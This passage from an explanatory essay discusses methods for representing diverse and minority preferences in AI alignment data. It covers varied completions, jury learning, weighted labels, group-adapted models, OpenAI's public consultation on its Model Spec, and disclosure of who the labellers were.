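Asking one model for varied answers worked better here than collecting ordinary answers from 21 models. The full results contain an exception to the researchers' claim that the method helped with every value and every way of adapting the models. When they put examples in the small model's instructions instead of tuning it, PRISM's original answers worked better for survival values.

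The labeller in this experiment was an AI model that applied one value consistently. The results therefore show that varied completions make a value easier to learn, but not how much better a model would learn from real people, who weigh several values at once. The diversity of the completions also depends on the model that writes them. If none of its four answers expresses a labeller's view, the labeller still cannot choose one that does.

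Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four completions in the first turn and for all four in later turns. The method needs few resources, but it may conflict with developers' preference for comparing completions that the policy would normally write. A model that has to reflect four different sets of values will write some completions that it would otherwise almost never produce.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

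A developer can preserve disagreement by collecting several labels for each pair and storing each label with the labeller's anonymous identifier. The identifiers show whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the completions for each of 2,582 prompts.

Having more people label each completion makes it more likely that a minority view is represented. If a tenth of the population objects to a completion, the chance of including at least one objector is 10 per cent with one randomly chosen labeller, 27 per cent with three and 65 per cent with ten. Ten labels cost ten times as much as one and are still too few to measure a split accurately, since a six-to-four vote is compatible with support of anywhere from about 30 to 85 per cent in the population.

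In Community Alignment, a model wrote the prompts that many people judged. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to leave out some of the most disputed subjects: politics, health, hate speech and human rights. Participants could raise these subjects in their own messages, but normally no one else judged the completions for those messages.

A developer can use the stored labels to train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each completion instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. A wide distribution means that people may disagree about that completion, and if they do, the average score is a poor guide to any one person's reaction.

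In jury learning, a model predicts how each labeller would judge a text, using the text and what is known about that person. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts its members' votes. In the earlier example of an answer that mocks a landlord's religion, suppose the 30 per cent who object are the members of that religion. A jury of ten that mirrors the pool has three members of the religion and seven other people, who each choose the mocking answer 73 per cent of the time, so that answer receives about 5.1 votes on average and narrowly wins. If members of the religion have five of the ten seats, it receives about 3.7 votes and loses.

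A jury lets anyone see and dispute the allocation of seats, which would otherwise depend on who happened to sign up for the work. However, the verdict's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts individual votes, and models predict a person's votes poorly when trained on few of that person's labels. Storing many of a labeller's choices with a personal profile also makes the labeller easier to identify, even without a name.

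### Giving some labellers more weight

To give more weight to labellers from a minority group that a text particularly affects, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested, a developer can multiply each label's contribution to the reward model's loss by a weight, w:

loss = −Σ w × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example of the mocking answer, objectors almost never choose it, and everyone else chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If objectors supply a share s of the labels and everyone else's labels have a weight of 1, the polite answer receives the higher reward when the weight on objectors' labels is above 0.46 × (1 − s) ÷ s.

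| Objectors' share of the labels | Weight that lets the polite answer win |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 8.8 |
| 1% | 46 |

Large weights make the data less reliable. With a weight of 8.8, one objector's misclick or unusual taste counts almost nine times as much as anyone else's. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, 1,000 labels that include 50 with a weight of 8.8 hold only about as much information as 400 equally weighted ones. Recruiting more people from the affected group would give it the same influence with less noise, but it costs more and may be difficult if the group is small.

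The developer must also decide which people a text affects. A joke about a religion affects its members, but an answer about abortion could be said to affect women, doctors, religious believers or everyone. If the developer decides this alone, the model depends less on who happened to be in the labeller pool and more on the company's own choices.

Developers already set weights when they choose a population to represent. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's answers as a weighted sum:

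share of the population giving an answer = Σ (group's share of the population × share of that group giving the answer)

This formula requires groups that do not overlap and together include everyone. Zhang and colleagues chose people who use generative AI as their target population in each country. Older people would have counted for more if the target had been all adults, assuming they use chatbots less. Both targets are defensible, but they could produce different models.

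### Models that adapt to a group

A developer can also give different people different answers, either by training several models or by making one model steerable, so that its answers depend on a stated group or set of values as well as on the prompt. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish steerability from two other aims, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A steerable model instructed to prioritize access for people with limited mobility should answer accordingly. A "distributional" model would give each answer as often as the population does. An "Overton" model, named after the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, would cover the main defensible positions.

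The simplest way to condition a model on a group is to describe the group in the model's instructions. A developer can also train the model with a code for each group, so that it learns how its responses should differ between groups, or train a small set of extra parameters for each group and add the set that matches the user's group.

Zhang and colleagues put ten prompts and the labeller's chosen completions into the model's instructions, without describing the labeller. With varied completions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama expressed self-expression values more than the original model in 86 per cent of comparisons, against 87 per cent after DPO. For traditional values the figures were 59 and 82 per cent, and for survival values 53 and 85 per cent. The examples worked well for self-expression values, which the model already tended to express, but training was much more effective for traditional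 and survival values, which it seldom expressed.

One objection to conditioning on groups is that it encourages stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may react strongly to a group's name and exaggerate differences that surveys of its members do not support. They think that demographic traits are most useful for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, and that developers should not assume each group has a single view.

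Using narrower groups makes each description more specific, but soon leaves too few people in each group. Of the 672 Americans in Community Alignment, about 12 per cent are Black and 12 per cent are 55 or older. If age and ethnicity were unrelated, only about ten participants would be both. A model trained on their choices could easily learn the tastes of those ten people instead of tastes shared by the millions in the group. Conditioning on a user's own past choices avoids this problem, but doesn't work for new users, who have no recorded choices.

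Adapted models could also isolate people from one another. Two users with opposite politics might ask the same question about immigration, receive opposite arguments, and each assume that theirs was the neutral answer. Zhao and colleagues found that tuning a model on a group's opinions can also change how readily it defers to its users on unrelated subjects.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that a single model also presents one outlook to everybody, and that people outside the majority have no alternative. An answer that covers several positions would reduce the risk of isolation, but it is longer, and somebody must decide which positions to include. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend steering models towards every preference, and they cite research on limiting personalisation. The objection is plausible, but neither they nor Zhao and colleagues measured whether people who use adapted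 models become more isolated.

### Asking the public about the rules

Recruiting a wider range of labellers has less effect when they apply rules that a company wrote, so a developer can ask the public about the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this for the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is disputed, and explained their choices. To avoid near-identical completions, OpenAI had three of the answers written to reflect different opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

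The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may come from preferences GPT-5 had already learned rather than from the Model Spec. Having GPT-5 rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from those earlier preferences.

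OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read participants' choices and suggested changes. In the other, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' rankings. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". Many participants also wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults. In these cases, the public's answers led OpenAI to clarify a rule but not to overturn one.

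One reason for such caution is that the study asked participants for their preferences on individual prompts and did not ask them to consider wider effects, such as what would happen if a model wrote millions of tailored political messages. But OpenAI kept the final decision and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The adopted changes were also made to a document, so they affect users only if OpenAI trains or instructs its models accordingly.

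*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later project, uses data from the same participants. They rated six criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add criteria of their own. The full published version keeps about 15,000 criteria, some of them conflicting, for 986 prompts. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt.

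One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the relevant Islamic context. The core version for that prompt includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives.

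Keeping every criterion does not remove the need for weights. To score an answer with the full version, the researchers add up the contributions of the criteria it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 10, the same as one that a single person rated 10. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion had only one rating and could not gain weight, even if everyone else would have supported it.

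Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants, 297 of whom were new. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. This difference is unsurprising because combining rankings cancels out some individual variation, but it means that the criteria predict the crowd's preferences better than an individual's. The full and core versions did about equally well, perhaps because the test answers seldom differed on the criteria that the core version dropped.

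### Disclosing who the labellers were

Publishing information about labellers lets other people judge whose preferences a model may have learned, although it does not change the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues documented the Community Alignment dataset by publishing the instructions word for word, the pay range, the collection dates, the attention tests and their pass marks, and participants' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics. They also explained where they missed their recruitment targets and why.

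The researchers describe the company that hired the participants only as a data labelling platform. Their demographic tables also do not separate out the people they removed, so readers cannot tell whether the quality checks excluded some groups more often than others. This matters because auditors judged participants partly on the reasons they wrote in English.

Companies may be more willing to disclose their rules than their labellers. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises users of its own products transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, mainly through that document. A published rule shows what the company intended, but two labeller pools could follow the same rule about respectful answers and choose different completions. A developer could also publish how many labellers it used, where they live, what test they passed, how often they disagreed and how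 it combined their labels, without naming anyone or releasing the comparisons.
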